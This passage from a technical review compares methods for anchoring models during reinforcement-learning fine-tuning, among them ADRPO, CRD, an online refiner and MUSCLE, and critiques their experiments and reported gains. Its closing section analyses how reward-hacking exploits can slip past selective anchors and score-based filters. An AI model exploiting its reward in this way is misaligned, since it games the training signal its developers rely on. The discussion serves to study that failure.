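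The second trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about audio recordings, with a reward based on whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on a separate benchmark was 68.6% before training, 74.2% with ordinary GRPO and 76.0% with ADRPO. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 1,000 questions, so the gap between the two methods would be about 18 answers. Halving the limit on advantages, which kept every output's anchor at or above half of β₀, gave 76.1%. Doubling the limit gave 75.7%, even though the coefficient for good answers then becomes negative and rewards moving away from the earlier model. The benefit evidently doesn't depend on how far the anchor loosens for good answers.

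Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on composition and on text. CRD scored 0.93 on composition, and its PickScore rose slightly, from 22.34 to 22.48. DiffusionNFT without an anchor to the original model scored 0.92, and its PickScore fell to 22.07. The two methods differed much more on text, where DiffusionNFT scored 0.97 for legibility but its ImageReward dropped from 0.87 to −0.81, while CRD scored 0.92 and kept its ImageReward at 0.87. Flow-GRPO with its ordinary KL penalty did about as well as CRD on both text measures, though Zhu and colleagues report that CRD trains considerably faster. They did not measure diversity.

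These comparisons are between whole methods. To test the reward scaling by itself, Zhu and colleagues ran CRD with and without it, and found that it sped up learning with little visible loss of quality. But multiplying by a score below 1 weakens the anchor on every imperfect picture, and we would expect the lower average strength alone to speed up learning. A constant anchor of the same average strength would have been a better control.

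These experiments can't show which rule is better, because they differ in the model, the reward, the training loss and the reference, and neither team tested the other's coefficient. A fair test would keep all of these and the average strength fixed, reverse only the dependence on the score, and compare the resulting models at equal reward on measures that training did not use. The better rule may well depend on the reward. When a program checks answers, as in the audio task, a high score is rarely an exploit, so ADRPO's assumption is reasonable. CRD's more cautious approach makes more sense when the reward is for legible text, because a model can easily raise that score while ruining the rest of the picture.

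### Letting the earlier model correct the new one

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace the coefficient with a rewritten answer. The new model answers a question. The frozen earlier model then reads both, copies the answer word for word if it is sound, and otherwise makes the smallest correction it can. The new model trains on the corrected version with an ordinary next-token loss, alongside its reward training. A filter discards any correction that doesn't raise the reward.

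For example, when the new model's answer breaks off mid-sentence, the refiner removes only the fragment. In one programming problem, it fixed an indexing error, which raised the reward from −0.3 to the maximum of 1. The loss was close to zero on the part of the program before the correction and high on the part after it.

This resembles the self-teachers in the previous section, because the weights stay frozen but the target depends on the prompt. The refiner doesn't pull the new model back to the answer the earlier model would have given on its own. For example, when asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, both models said the tortoise. The refiner was shown that answer and changed it to the hare.

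Ma and colleagues first compared the refiner to a KL penalty and to no restraint, using PPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, scored by a reward model, and programming, scored by tests. The results were similar on both tasks. Without restraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the KL penalty, the reward and the divergence from the original model both levelled off. With the refiner, both kept rising.

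Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was not neutral. They wanted to study conditions where a fixed anchor gets in the way, so they raised the learning rate until KL-penalised training began to collapse, then tuned the KL coefficient until it was stable again. For dialogue, they plot only the training reward, the divergence and the refiner loss, so it is unclear whether the extra reward made the conversations better.

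The programming results have an outside test. Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, with and without the refiner, and tested it on four other benchmarks. The settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for plain DAPO. All figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
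| Earlier model | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| DAPO with refiner | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

The relative gain over DAPO is about 13%. The paper gives it as 30.8%, but that is the gain over the starting model. Training took 26.3 hours, compared with 17.8 for DAPO, and Ma and colleagues did not give DAPO the extra time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from anchoring. In the programming task, the refiner is given the reward, and the filter keeps only programs that score higher than the model's own. The new model therefore receives worked corrections to problems it got wrong, and would learn from them even if it needed no anchor. The share of programs the refiner improved fell during training, eventually to fewer than one in ten, so the refiner had less influence as the model overtook it.

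### Keeping correct answers through a model update

All of these rules judge an output by its score. Research on replacing one version of a model with the next has long used a simpler criterion, namely whether the old model got the example right. A negative flip is an example that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. Over N examples with correct answers yᵢ, the negative-flip rate is

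$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

Average accuracy doesn't show these flips. If accuracy on 100 questions rises from 80% to 85%, the new model may have gained five correct answers and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 15. Users notice the losses because requests that used to work no longer do.

Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation for image classifiers in 2021. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as training the new model on the task while also minimising its KL divergence from the old model's predictions. Examples that the old model classified correctly get more weight, so the new model can depart from the old model's mistakes. The method reduced negative flips when developers changed a classifier's architecture,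 and another team later applied it to text classifiers.

However, selecting examples may not be necessary. Schumann and colleagues took a weighted average of the old and new models' weights, which draws the new model towards the old one on every input. On three text-classification datasets, this cut negative flips by up to a factor of three without reducing the new model's accuracy, and it outperformed a distillation method from that later work.

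Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They considered a developer who replaces the underlying model, say Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrains a small task-specific adapter on top of it. MUSCLE trains this adapter further and chooses which model to imitate for each token of the training text. If the model in training already predicts the right token, it learns to match the new model's probabilities; otherwise, it learns to match the old model's. The old model may be wrong there too, but Echterhoff and colleagues accept this because they think users cope better with familiar mistakes than with new ones.

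The table compares ordinary retraining with MUSCLE. HellaSwag tests sentence completion, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and all figures are percentages:

| Update and task | Flips, ordinary | Flips, MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 10.3 | 6.1 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 11.6 | 7.6 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Llama 1 to 2, school mathematics | 8.5 | 7.6 | 33.1 | 36.7 |
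| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 3.1 | 3.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 5.9 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

The paper's headline 40% reduction in negative flips comes from the first row. But a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind, including negative flips. MUSCLE cut total errors on HellaSwag by 24%, and if negative flips had fallen by the same proportion, they would have dropped to 7.8%. By this estimate, more than half of the reduction comes from higher accuracy and the rest from a closer match to the old model. Echterhoff and colleagues suspect that accuracy improved because the method combines the knowledge of two teachers. When the old model was very weak, as Phi 1 was at mathematics, following it did more harm than good.

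In a test on PIQA, MUSCLE's rule reduced flips by 34%, and following the old model on every token reduced them by 26%. Following it only on the tokens it got right, which is the rule closest to focal distillation, reduced them by just 20%.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and none was trained on a reward. The replay methods DPH-RL and TAR have the same aim in reward training.

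### When the signal is wrong

A uniform penalty restrains even exploits that no one has recognised, while a selective rule restrains an exploit only if its signal is correct for that output, and any of the signals above can be wrong.

ADRPO is the most exposed to reward hacking, because an exploit raises an output's score and a higher score loosens the anchor. CRD handles that case better but leaves low-scoring outputs almost unanchored, so it does little to restore a model whose images have degraded so badly that they score near zero. GARDO depends on its extra scorers making different errors from the reward. A glossy style that outscores 95% of the batch on the reward, 90% on aesthetics and 90% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of only 0.05, so GARDO would probably leave it unanchored even if people disliked it.

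The refiner's filter has a similar weakness, because it discards corrections that lower the reward, and removing an exploit usually does. The refiner also doesn't catch every falsehood. It left unchanged the doubtful claim that a honey mushroom had "been found in space debris", which Ma and colleagues count as accurate. Focal distillation needs correct labels. MUSCLE can carry over the old model's biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues mention but did not examine.

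Resetting the reference makes such failures harder to undo. If GARDO's gate misses an exploit, the next reset makes it part of the reference, and later penalties keep the model close to it. Zhu and colleagues point out that when the reference moves, even small changes compound from round to round, as they do in reward-weighted training without an anchor. A moving-average reference slows this build-up but doesn't stop it.

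This is why CRD keeps a second, fixed reference. How quickly the moving reference follows the model still matters. When Zhu and colleagues let it follow quickly, a model trained to produce legible text ended up producing plain lettering on flat backgrounds.

GARDO has no fixed reference after its first reset. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of text training, its text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, diversity from 21.6 to 21.0 and the composition score from 0.65 to 0.60. These three measures declined slowly without collapsing. The resets may not be the cause, since HPSv3 also fell in the DiffusionNFT experiment, from 11.51 to 10.04 between 400 and 1,200 steps, under a uniform penalty with no resets.
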